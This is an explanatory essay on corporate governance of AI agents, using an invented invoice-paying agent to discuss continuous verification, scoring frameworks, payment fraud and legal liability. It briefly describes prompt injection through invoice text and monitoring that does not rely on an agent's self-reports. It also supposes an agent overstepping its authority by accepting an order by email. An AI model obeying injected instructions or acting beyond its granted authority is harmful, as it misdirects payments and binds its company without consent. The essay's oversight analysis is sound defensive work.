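# Corporate AI governance: verifying, overseeing and answering for AI in autonomous workflows

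## How AI agents work inside a company

Corporate AI governance is how a company approves AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, monitors their results and deals with what goes wrong. Many of these systems produce something for a person to use, such as a sales forecast or a draft letter. Companies now also run AI systems that take actions themselves, such as paying invoices, changing records and writing code. Often nobody checks each step, and the company is usually responsible for the result.

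One proposal for governing AI agents treats every deployed model as a possible source of loss. A company that follows it renews its trust in a model through repeated, mostly automated checks instead of relying on a single approval at the start. This practice is called continuous verification. Whether it can work depends heavily on how the systems are built and who can change them.

### From a model to an agent

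An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output using numbers fixed during training. The models in today's business agents are mostly language models. They take in text, often with images or documents, and assign a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Software draws a fragment from those probabilities and repeats the process to build the output. A model by itself only computes outputs from inputs, so it has no access to a bank account and keeps nothing from one request to the next.

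A company turns an AI model into an agent that can do a job by adding instructions, tools, credentials and memory. The instructions are a standing text that the company puts in front of every task. Tools are functions that the surrounding software can run when the model's output calls for them, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give those tools access to the company's systems. Memory is stored text, such as notes on earlier cases, that the software later adds to the model's input.

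An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps through software tools to reach a goal it was given. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can start a payment or submit a government filing (International Business Times, *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?*, 2026). What an agent can do depends largely on which tools the company connects. In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) distinguishes letting a purchasing agent read a supplier's catalogue from letting it place orders without approval, which calls for spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes.

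*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, describes a loop in which an agent takes in information, plans, calls a tool, reviews the result and updates its memory, sometimes handing over to another agent. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) point out in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that some agents also start further copies of themselves, so a company may not have a fixed number of agents to track.

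### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice for 40 office chairs at €46 each, €1,840 in all.

1. An ordinary program notices the email, converts the PDF to text and sends the model one long input, made up of the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the invoice.
2. The model returns a request to look up the purchase order whose number appears on the invoice. The program runs the lookup and adds the answer, 40 chairs at €46, to the model's input.
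3. The model requests the warehouse's delivery record, which shows that 40 chairs arrived. Invoice, order and delivery agree. Accountants call this a three-way match.
4. The model requests the bank details in the company's supplier file, compares them with the ones on the invoice, and searches past payments for the same invoice number in case someone has already paid it.
5. With no discrepancy and an amount below the approval limit, the model requests a payment. The program passes the request to the payment system under the agent's credentials, and the money leaves.
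6. The model requests an entry in the ledger, adds a short note on what it checked, and the run ends.

When an AI agent makes a payment, the model has no direct access to the bank. It writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program carries out the request or refuses it. A company can write "never pay more than €5,000 without approval" into the model's instructions, but that limit holds only as long as the model follows them. The company can also set the limit in the payment system, which will reject a larger payment whatever the model produces.

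Nobody programmed steps 2 to 4 as a fixed sequence, either. If only 36 chairs had arrived, the model might have held the invoice, written to the warehouse or paid for 36. Its choice would depend on its instructions and could vary somewhat from one run to the next.

An autonomous workflow is a business process in which an agent completes most steps without a person approving each one. The example from here on is an invented company whose agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a day on 250 working days a year. The agent may pay up to €5,000 without approval, and anything larger goes to a person. It makes five costly errors a day, such as paying the same invoice twice or paying for goods that never came, and each costs the company €400 on average. These figures are also invented, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

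Over a year, the agent handles 250,000 invoices and makes 1,250 costly errors, so it avoids them on 99.5% of invoices. The errors still cost €500,000 a year, or €2,000 a day, an average of €2 per invoice handled. Whether that is too much depends on how much the clerks cost before and how often they made mistakes, neither of which the example specifies.

The €400 average also doesn't show how many errors the agent could make at once. A tired clerk might get one invoice wrong, but an agent that starts to misread a common invoice layout can misread every invoice with that layout on the same day, before anyone notices the first mistake. The payment limit applies to each invoice separately, so the worst case is 1,000 wrong payments of €5,000, totalling €5 million in a day. Nothing in the example makes such a day likely.

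### What separates an agent from ordinary automation

Companies were automating invoice payments long before language models existed. A conventional program follows written rules. If the totals on the invoice, the order and the delivery record match, it pays; otherwise, it puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. It can easily fail when a supplier sends an unfamiliar layout or explains a part-delivery in a sentence at the bottom of the page. An agent can often handle both, which is why a company would want one. But this flexibility has drawbacks, three of which matter for governance.

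An AI agent can take different steps with the same invoice on Monday and on Tuesday, because the software draws each fragment of text from a set of probabilities. Mirto and colleagues add that runs also differ because the agent's plan branches depending on what it finds, and because tools are sometimes unavailable. They conclude that testers have to determine how much variation is acceptable, since they can no longer reasonably expect an agent to repeat an earlier result exactly.

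An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. The conventional program picks the total and the account number out of the invoice and ignores everything else. A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text in the same input, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the company's text as instructions. A line in the invoice such as "our bank details have changed, please pay the account below" may therefore sway the agent. This means that people outside the company can influence the agent by sending it a document, even if they have no account on any of the company's systems.

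Finally, the model can change even when the company's own software doesn't. Most companies use a model over the internet, on computers run by the provider or a cloud company. Providers release new versions and retire old ones. Some let customers stay on a dated version for a time, but eventually retire that too, and a customer that asked for "the latest" may get a different model without doing anything. A newer model is usually better overall, but it may be worse at something the company relied on, such as noticing that two invoices with different numbers bill for the same delivery. Memory and edits to the instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. Mirto and colleagues therefore want the evidence about an agent updated after deployment.

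The contrast between agents and conventional software is easy to overstate. Conventional software also gets updates from outside and also fails in combination with other systems. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that they compare agents with a simplified picture of testing, and they regard established testing methods as still necessary. For example, an ordinary test will find the bug in a payment tool that rounds amounts wrongly.

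### Who controls what

A provider is a company that develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others. It may be either the laboratory that trains the model or the software firm that builds an application on top of it. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own business. A user is a person who works with the system day to day.

| Party | In the invoice example | What it controls |
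|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The laboratory that sells access to the model | Training, built-in safeguards, which versions are on offer and when they retire |
| Application builder | The software firm that sells the invoice agent | The loop, the available tools, the default instructions, which model the agent calls, what the logs record |
| Deployer | The company that owes the money | Whether to use the agent and on which invoices, its credentials and payment limits, who reviews its work, when to switch it off |
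| User | The accounts clerk | Day-to-day requests, and decisions on the invoices that the agent passes on |

No party in the table controls everything that determines a payment. The deployer sets the limits but cannot inspect the model's training, and the model provider has probably never seen one of the company's invoices. The table omits the supplier, whose text goes straight into the model's input. Law and contract determine who pays when a payment goes wrong, and control over the cause is only one factor.

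In practice, one company often fills two of these roles. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 47% of organisations combined pre-built agents with components of their own, 20% built their own and 21% relied entirely on pre-built ones. By those figures, about two-thirds of deployers also build at least part of their applications, so they cannot blame a vendor for every fault in the application. According to Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), the company ran the survey with the research firm Material among more than 500 technical leaders. Technical leaders are more likely than most people to build things, and Anthropic sells models to application builders.

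### How many companies use agents, and how often they report trouble

Government statisticians have the best samples, but they mostly ask about AI in general, not agents. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of American businesses using AI in any function stayed between 17% and 20%, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only 10% of those used it extensively. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) comes closest to counting agents, but it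 groups them with chatbots. It found that 19.2% of businesses used AI and that 28.2% of those, or about 5% of all businesses, had "virtual agents or chat bots".

Companies with a commercial interest in AI report far higher figures. IBM, which sells AI and consulting, paid the polling firm Censuswide to survey 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf in September, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 35% said they were running agents in production (IBM, 2026). The software company SAS paid for a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, nearly 90% of whom said agents play some decision-making role in their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells assurance services, polled 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies and reported a figure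 of 91%, which includes companies that are only piloting agents, according to Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026).

Much of the gap comes from who is counted. Even for AI in general, the Federal Reserve (2026) lists US adoption estimates of 18% and 78% from about the same time. The lower one counts every firm equally. The higher one comes from a different survey and weights firms by number of employees, so a few very large adopters raise it a lot. Agents are probably common in big companies, at least on trial, and rare in small ones.

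Fewer companies let agents handle money. In December 2026, EY published a second survey, conducted with the economic research firm Oxford Economics, of 1,754 senior business and government leaders in 25 countries. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents did lower-risk internal work for 83% of respondents, but could initiate financial transactions at only 21% of organisations. Agents at the invented company can initiate such transactions.

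In the same survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. EY did not assess severity, and without it the figure means little. The invented company, with five costly errors a day, would qualify on its first day, and nearly any business that runs an agent at volume would also qualify. IBM found that 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management within a year. That figure covers every kind of AI and, as Nordqvist notes, shows that someone escalated a problem but not how it ended. In November, DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covered research by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which half of firms reported security incidents involving agents.

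The most useful figure is a lower one from EY's American poll. According to Neely, 36% of the companies piloting or deploying agents had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. This at least excludes trivial incidents, although the executives judged for themselves what was material, and the incident need not have involved an agent. To replace the invented numbers with its own, a company would need to know its errors per thousand transactions and the cost of each one, which yes-or-no questions to executives can't provide.

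## What it means to verify trust continuously

### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

A company that lets an agent pay invoices trusts it with money. Trust here is the company's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* draws this distinction for people. Verification means gathering evidence about whether a specific claim is true, such as that the agent never pays the same invoice twice.

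A company can have any one of these without the other two. A finance director who liked the demonstration may trust an untested agent that pays some invoices twice. Another untested agent may be very good at matching invoices with orders, while clerks who remember a worse product redo all its work by hand. A careful test may show that an agent is unfit to make payments, which gives the company verification but neither trust nor a trustworthy agent. The most dangerous combination is an agent that passes its tests but is still untrustworthy, perhaps because the test invoices were all in English and a third of the suppliers write in Polish.

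Trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. Nobody can therefore say whether an agent is trustworthy without naming the task. The company might reasonably trust its agent to pay invoices of up to €5,000 but not to edit the supplier file.

A company needs only a thinner kind of trust in an invoice agent, which the philosopher Paul Faulkner calls "predictive trust". This means relying on the other party and believing that it will do the job. Apart from this sense, many philosophers would say that nobody can trust a tool. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the usual view that people only rely on things like chairs and the weather, so a chair that collapses disappoints its owner without betraying him.

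Even so, trusting and checking are in some tension. The philosopher Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who asks a driver to go straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. Predictive trust survives checking better, since more evidence improves the prediction. But if a clerk re-examines all 1,000 invoices each day, the company saves little by using an agent. So people have to leave most of the agent's work unexamined, and the company has to trust the agent with whatever the automated checks don't cover.

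### How it differs from approval, audit and proof

Continuous verification is repeated, mostly automated checking of whether a deployed system still meets the conditions on which the company approved it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose writing such conditions down in a "readiness contract", a list of the minimum that must be observably true before an agent counts as fit for use. For the invoice agent, the list might be:

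- The model is the version that the company approved.
- The agent can reach the order and delivery records.
- The payment system still rejects any payment above €5,000 that no person has approved.
- A set of sample invoices with known answers still comes out right.
- A named employee is responsible for the agent.

Software checks each condition on the list on a schedule and again after any known change. If a condition fails, the company has lost part of its reason for allowing the next payment, though that payment may still be correct. Levy and Berger don't expect such checks to prove that an agent's answers are correct in general. Other writers use the term differently. Leebaert (2026), for example, uses it in *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track* to mean testing AI decision by decision.

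One-off approval relies on evidence from a single date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machines whose software learns, calls certification based on such evidence "poorly matched" to systems that keep changing.

In a periodic audit, someone examines past work, perhaps once a year. At the invented company, the agent would handle 250,000 invoices between annual audits. Lupo and colleagues add that there are too few auditors to review every agent separately. However, an auditor can ask whether the company chose sensible conditions, which an automated check can't do.

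A mathematical proof gives certainty only about a model of the system. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a shop's refund department, where no employee may decide on their own refund claim. In earlier work they had shown how to prove that a model of the department obeys this rule. The proof doesn't stop an employee from deciding on their own claim in practice. To catch that, someone has to compare records of what the department does with the model of what it should do, and keep comparing them as new records arrive. Fettke and Reisig call this continuous trust.

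### Where the idea comes from

The slogan "never trust, always verify" sums up zero trust, an approach to computer security that the analyst John Kindervag introduced in 2010 in Forrester's *No More Chewy Centers*. According to ISC2's *CISO Best Practices Cheat Sheet* (2025), his report opens with Philip Cummings, an employee of TeleData Communications who sold customers' personal data for $60 a time. About 30,000 records left the company, and a hidden mechanism he had installed kept leaking data for two years after he left. Security designed to keep outsiders out could not stop him because it trusted everyone inside.

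*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), from the American standards agency NIST, describes how zero trust works. Each time someone asks for access to a file or system, software checks who is asking and in what role, whether their device is healthy and how sensitive the resource is. These checks only control access, so they would let an agent with valid credentials pay the same invoice twice. Continuous verification applies the principle that approval is never permanent to how well a system does its work. It is arguably closer in spirit to "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb Ronald Reagan liked to quote, than to zero trust, because the company does let the agent pay.

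Corporate law went through a similar change much earlier. *Trust platforms* (Backer, 2024) describes a shift from trusting people's character to trusting compliance systems, and then to trusting measurement. In a 1963 case about the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, a Delaware court held that directors could rely on their subordinates' honesty until something made them suspicious, and had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage". By 1996, in the Caremark case, another Delaware court expected directors to try in good faith to ensure that the company had an adequate system for reporting problems. Stone v. Ritter confirmed this in 2006. Since then, in Backer's account, companies have increasingly turned such systems into data and ratings, some of which outside platforms produce and consume, so people deciding whether to trust a company now have to trust the technology that rates it.

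Backer does not claim that each stage caused the next, and his article is about companies and their managers, not AI agents in particular. But the 1963 presumption that people are honest until they give cause for suspicion fits agents badly. An agent has no character to presume good, and its record may come from a version of the model that the provider has since replaced.

### The argument for repeated checks

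The case for continuous verification has four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on things that can change after the company approves it.
2. Old evidence supports the approval only while those things stay the same.
3. The company bears the loss when the agent goes wrong.
4. Automated checks can detect the changes that matter at a bearable cost.

If all four are true, the company should renew its trust through repeated checks instead of letting the original approval stand.

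The claim that agents change is hard to dispute. Besides new model versions, Levy and Berger list less visible causes, such as an outdated search index, a change in the format of a tool's data or an expired permission. The agent may still produce plausible output after any of these. They describe an agent that staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built and begun to use for sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, nobody knew. This is a single anecdote, and they give no figures for how often agents degrade. A company can remove one cause of change by running a fixed model on its own computers, but it still can't stop its suppliers from sending new invoice layouts.

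The premise about old evidence is too strong, because some earlier assurance can survive a change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) implies this by treating maintenance as the work that determines whether it does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that an updated component that still keeps to its agreed inputs and outputs may need only a local re-check, while a change to the boundaries between components may undo several conclusions at once. If the company replaces its PDF converter with one that produces exactly the same text, it needs to test the converter and little else. A new model puts nearly every earlier result in doubt, although the successor to a model that handled 250,000 invoices well is still more likely to work well than a completely unknown model. The company therefore needs to know which evidence depended on which component,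 so Levy and Berger start with a map of everything the agent depends on.

In the invoice example, the money leaves the company's own account, so the company bears the loss first, even if it later recovers some of it from a vendor. This gives the company a reason to check, but only as long as the checks cost less than the losses they prevent.

That leaves the claim that automated checks can do the job affordably, and here I would separate cost from detection.

 

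Suppose a model update doubles the agent's costly errors from five to ten a day, adding €2,000 a day. With an annual audit, the problem will go unnoticed for half a year on average, or 125 working days, and cost €250,000. A weekly check that catches it cuts the average delay to two and a half working days and the cost to €5,000. A daily check cuts the cost to about €1,000. Nearly all the savings come from moving from yearly to weekly checks, so continuous verification doesn't require constant checking. Levy and Berger warn that frequent checks cost more, slow the work down and produce more noise, and they advise stricter checks only for agents that do more critical work.

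The calculation assumes that the check detects the change. An expired permission or a new version number is easy to detect. A rise in errors from 0.5% to 1% of invoices is much harder, because a small sample may contain no errors. Published evidence on detection is also thin. Levy and Berger tested a prototype auditor, itself built on a language model, in six scenarios. It reached the expected verdict in all six, but they had written both the scenarios and the expected verdicts, and they didn't measure how often it would miss faults or raise false alarms. The argument therefore works well for changes that leave an obvious trace, but for subtler ones it depends on tests that the company may not have.

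### What the checks leave out

One objection is that automated checks cover only what someone has found a way to measure. The company can count duplicate payments, but it can't easily count the suppliers who are annoyed by the agent's emails. The best reply is that an annual auditor would miss much of this too, and that a limited check is still useful if the company draws an equally limited conclusion from it. Levy and Berger's auditor marks whatever it can't confirm as unknown instead of passing it. This answers the objection only if managers treat "unknown" as a gap that someone has to fill by other means. In their review, Mirto and colleagues conclude that monitoring an agent in operation is necessary but doesn't replace the other evidence about it.

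The checker may also need checking, because it can break, and if it uses an AI model, it can drift for the same reasons as the agent, as Levy and Berger concede about their own prototype. If the company adds another model to check the first, that model will need checking too. The company can instead make the last check simple enough for a person to inspect, such as an ordinary program that compares two invoice numbers. It can also plant an invoice that it knows to be a duplicate and see whether the checker flags it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for changes in an agent's behaviour to be detected independently of the agent, without relying on the agent's own reports. The checker can still fail, but these measures make it much less likely that the agent and the checker will fail together unnoticed.

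A long run of passing scores may also lead people to stop checking. The size of this risk depends partly on how someone arrives at the score.

### The Trustworthy AI Posture framework

Lupo and colleagues make a full case for continuous verification in their Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP) framework. "Posture" is a computer security term for the current state of an organisation's protections. A company using the framework starts with a claim its management is willing to answer for. It breaks the claim down into objectives, lists the risks to each objective and ties each risk to tests. It also gives every item a weight and a minimum success rate.

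Each test returns only success or failure, and its score is the share of successes over a period. For each risk, the software takes a weighted average of the test scores, compares it with the minimum and passes the result up to the next level, where it repeats the calculation. The software shows the final score as a red, amber or green light. The company can run the procedure on a schedule or whenever something changes. The method is the same for any claim, so a company could use it for both Australian and European rules.

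Lupo and colleagues work through an example with a fictional firm of 2,000 people that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot (an AI assistant for office work) and a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The claim is that both tools protect data and resist manipulation.

| Branch | Test | Weight within branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (60% of total) | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
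| | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| | Logs record every interaction | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| | Controls block unapproved AI apps | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Resistance to manipulation (40% of total) | Simulated attacks before release | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | Protection against abusive prompts in use | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| | Secure login | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Data protection averages 0.85 and passes its minimum of 0.80. Resistance to manipulation averages 0.77 and fails because three out of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The weighted total is about 81.8% (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77), which is above the board's threshold of 80%. The firm gets a light that Lupo and colleagues call "Green with Exceptions".

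Lupo and colleagues compare the method to a supermarket bill, which reduces many items to one total. But a euro saved on bread makes up for a euro spent on cheese, whereas well-labelled files don't stop an attacker from manipulating the agent. With perfect scores for data protection, eight out of ten simulated attacks could succeed and the total would still be 80.8%. Lupo and colleagues recognise that averaging can dilute a failure, but reply that the failed branch stays visible and someone has to fix it. That helps, provided that the people who see the green light also read the exceptions.

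In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) instead proposes making certain checks mandatory, so that an agent may not act if any of them fails or has an unknown result, however good the others are. He compared this rule with a weighted score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. With published example settings, the score let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After he retuned it with hindsight, it did as well as the mandatory checks. He also proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that each sometimes occur alone, the two rules always agree only if the score's threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, in which case any single warning stops the action regardless of its weight.

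This is also the best available reply to the worry about complacency. Under Zabolotnii's rules, low confidence can reduce what an agent may do, but high confidence never exempts it from a check, and a person's approval of an action lapses if the relevant versions change before the agent acts. Neither he nor Lupo and colleagues measured how managers respond to good scores, so the reply is untested.

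Lupo and colleagues evaluated their framework by comparing it with 13 existing frameworks on a scale of their own design, not by testing it in a working company. Only theirs reached the level they had set for continuous assurance, and they acknowledge that the scale might favour it. Oddly, the scale doesn't let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, although the framework's own scoring does. The evaluation shows that the framework's parts fit together and that its scores can be calculated, but it provides no evidence that a company with a green light loses less money than one with a red light.

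Mandatory checks also have limits, because no way of combining results can make up for a missing check. When Zabolotnii had another vendor's model write 124 more cases blind, both his rule and the retuned score let through 35 of the 79 actions they should have stopped.

### When the supplier's bank details are false

Suppose a thief with a stolen password replaces the chair supplier's account number in the company's supplier file during the night. The thief has also intercepted the supplier's email and put the same false number on the PDF invoice. At six in the morning, the invoice agent passes every check on its list. It finds nothing wrong, since the bank details on the invoice match those in the file, and pays the thief €1,840.

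The company's trust could have been justified whether or not it lost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. Justified trust can still turn out badly, and a company can trust an untested agent for a month without losing money.

Whether the company's trust was justified depends on what it trusted the agent to do. If the task was to compare invoices with the company's records, the trust was justified, because the company had good evidence that the agent could do this, and the agent did it. If the task was to send the money to the right supplier, the company also needed evidence that its records were accurate, and nothing on its list provided any. Its trust in the whole payment process was therefore not justified. Fraudsters have been changing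 suppliers' bank details for a long time, so the company could have foreseen the risk.

Fettke and Reisig's scheme helps explain why the checks failed. They sort processes by whether they occur in the world, in the records and in the model of what should happen. Here, a proper payment to the chair supplier appears in the records and fits the model, but it never took place. They attribute such cases to flawed observations. Comparing the records with the model can't reveal the flaw, so running the same checks every minute would have made no difference.

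The company needed evidence from outside the records. A clerk could have called the supplier on a phone number the company had before the change. Or the payment system could hold any payment to an account changed in the past ten days, unless a clerk has confirmed the change. That rule would have stopped the €1,840 without any judgement about whether the change was honest. It would also delay some payments to suppliers who really had switched banks.

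## Who pays when a company's AI causes harm

The company that sent €1,840 to a thief probably still owes the supplier for the chairs, because a debtor who pays the wrong person generally still owes the money. The supplier can therefore demand another €1,840, and the company has to try to recover the first payment from the thief. It may be able to pass on part of the loss through insurance, a contract or a lawsuit, depending on the country and on how careful each side was. The AI agent's role in requesting the payment changes the legal position less than one might expect.

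### Three meanings of "liability"

In law, a liability is a duty to pay someone, for example as compensation for harm. In accounting, under the international standard IAS 37, a company records a liability for a claim when a past event has left it with an obligation, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount. If payment is possible but not probable, or the company cannot estimate the amount, it instead describes a "contingent liability" in the notes to its accounts. In everyday speech, a liability is anything that may cost money, such as an old boiler.

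A deployed model is a liability only in the everyday sense, not the accounting one. Like a delivery van, it can cause harm that leaves the company with a debt, but it isn't itself a debt. The invented company can expect its agent to make 1,250 errors next year that cost €500,000 in total, but it can't record that sum as a liability now, because IAS 37 doesn't let companies book future operating losses. If a supplier sues over something the agent did in March, the company may have a contingent liability, and if the supplier wins, the company has a legal duty to pay.

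Many of the agent's errors would never lead to such a lawsuit, because the company loses its own money:

| What the agent does | Who loses first | Who may have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the chair supplier twice | The company | The company, which can ask for €1,840 back |
| Pays for chairs that never came | The company | The company, against the supplier |
| Rejects a genuine invoice as a duplicate | The supplier | The supplier, for €1,840 and perhaps interest |
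| Emails one supplier's bank details to another | The supplier whose details leaked, if someone misuses them | That supplier |

The €500,000 is therefore a poor guide to what the company might owe other people. It probably owes them much less in an ordinary year, but a single leak could cost them far more than the €400 an average error costs the company.

### Negligence, and how to prove it

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, takes less care than a reasonable company would, and causes harm as a result. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

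B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that a phone call to confirm a supplier's new bank details costs €10 of a clerk's time, and that one such change in 100 is fraudulent. With €1,840 at stake, P × L is €18.40, so the company should make the call. If only one change in 1,000 were fraudulent, P × L would be €1.84 and skipping the call would look reasonable, at least until one counts the later invoices that would go to the same account.

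Courts rarely have such figures, and both sides may have been careless. In the American case Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford, one car dealer bought 20 Ford Explorers from another and paid about $736,000 to a hacker who had got into the seller's email. In 2018, an appeals court sent the case back so that a lower court could decide whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss. A court could treat the chairs the same way, weighing the company's failure to call against the supplier's failure to protect its email, without needing to know how a language model works.

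In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly argues that courts don't always have to "pierce the black box." If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. An invoice paid twice is a similar case, since the bank statement shows both payments and an ordinary program could have blocked the second. It is harder to infer fault from the payment to the thief, because the agent compared the records correctly and a careful clerk might have paid too. Someone who blames the company for that payment has to name a precaution and show that a reasonable company would have taken it.

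Negligence is hard to prove while few people agree on which precautions are reasonable for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Continuous verification could help either side in such a case. Records of regular checks are evidence that the company took care. But if a weekly check showed that costly errors had doubled to ten a day and nobody acted, the same records would be the best evidence against the company. Skipping the checks to avoid creating that evidence would be a mistake, because the company would go on losing an extra €2,000 a day and a court might well regard the lack of checks as careless too.

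### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts in many countries apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Paying invoices is not one of them, so a supplier suing the invented company would have to rely on its contract or on negligence.

How courts will treat the companies that build AI models is less clear. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on them under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. People who are harmed would then have to show that the maker was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Legislators could decide otherwise. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley summed up his preferred rule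 at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 as "if you break it, you pay for it". He plans a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Negligence and strict liability give companies different incentives. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear the losses. Under strict liability, the company pays for those accidents too. This gives it a reason to consider how many tasks to give an agent, as well as how carefully the agent does each one, and to take precautions that a court would never notice were missing. The main objection to strict liability is that a company that did everything right still has to pay, and may give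 up a useful system as a result. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on how well courts can judge precautions from the outside. Courts can easily judge a missing duplicate check, but they have much more difficulty judging a choice made in training a model.

Product liability is a partial form of strict liability because the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. People can claim for injury, damage to their property and the loss of data they don't use for work.

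The directive offers the invented company almost nothing, because its agent loses money and financial loss is not on the list of covered harms. In a similar example from Hennis, a sales team's agent merges two customers' records and destroys one customer's history. The directive doesn't cover that either, because the records are work data. It would be more useful to a person whose home was flooded by a defective heating agent.

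However, the directive could create a new risk for some deployers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. This could affect the many organisations that build part of their agents themselves. Courts have not yet had the chance to decide how much a company can change an agent's tools or instructions before this rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers, while the directive covers compensation.

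### Employees, agents and tools

An employer is usually responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Agency law has a related rule for contracts. An agent is a person or company authorized to act for someone else, called the principal, and contracts the agent makes within that authority bind the principal. Contracts outside it can also bind the principal if the principal gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority.

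The law doesn't recognise an AI agent as a person, so it is not an agent in the legal sense. It can't owe anyone a duty and has nothing to pay with. A company might use this to try to avoid liability, arguing that no employee did anything wrong and that the software is responsible for itself.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused him the discount because its policy required customers to apply before the flight. In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian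 dollars in damages and fees. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

The ruling still stands, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also concerned wrong information, whereas an agent can also take actions. Suppose the chair supplier emails to ask if the company wants 40 more chairs. The invoice agent has no authority to place orders, but it can send email, and it replies yes. The supplier then makes the chairs. If a clerk had sent that reply, the company might well owe another €1,840, provided the supplier had good reason to think the clerk could place orders. By the reasoning in Moffatt, the company would be no less liable because software wrote the email. It could still argue that a reasonable supplier wouldn't take orders from an accounts department.

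A court in California is considering whether the software vendor is responsible as well. In Mobley v. Workday, a proposed class action that began in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them when they applied to other companies. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, had acted as the employers' agent.

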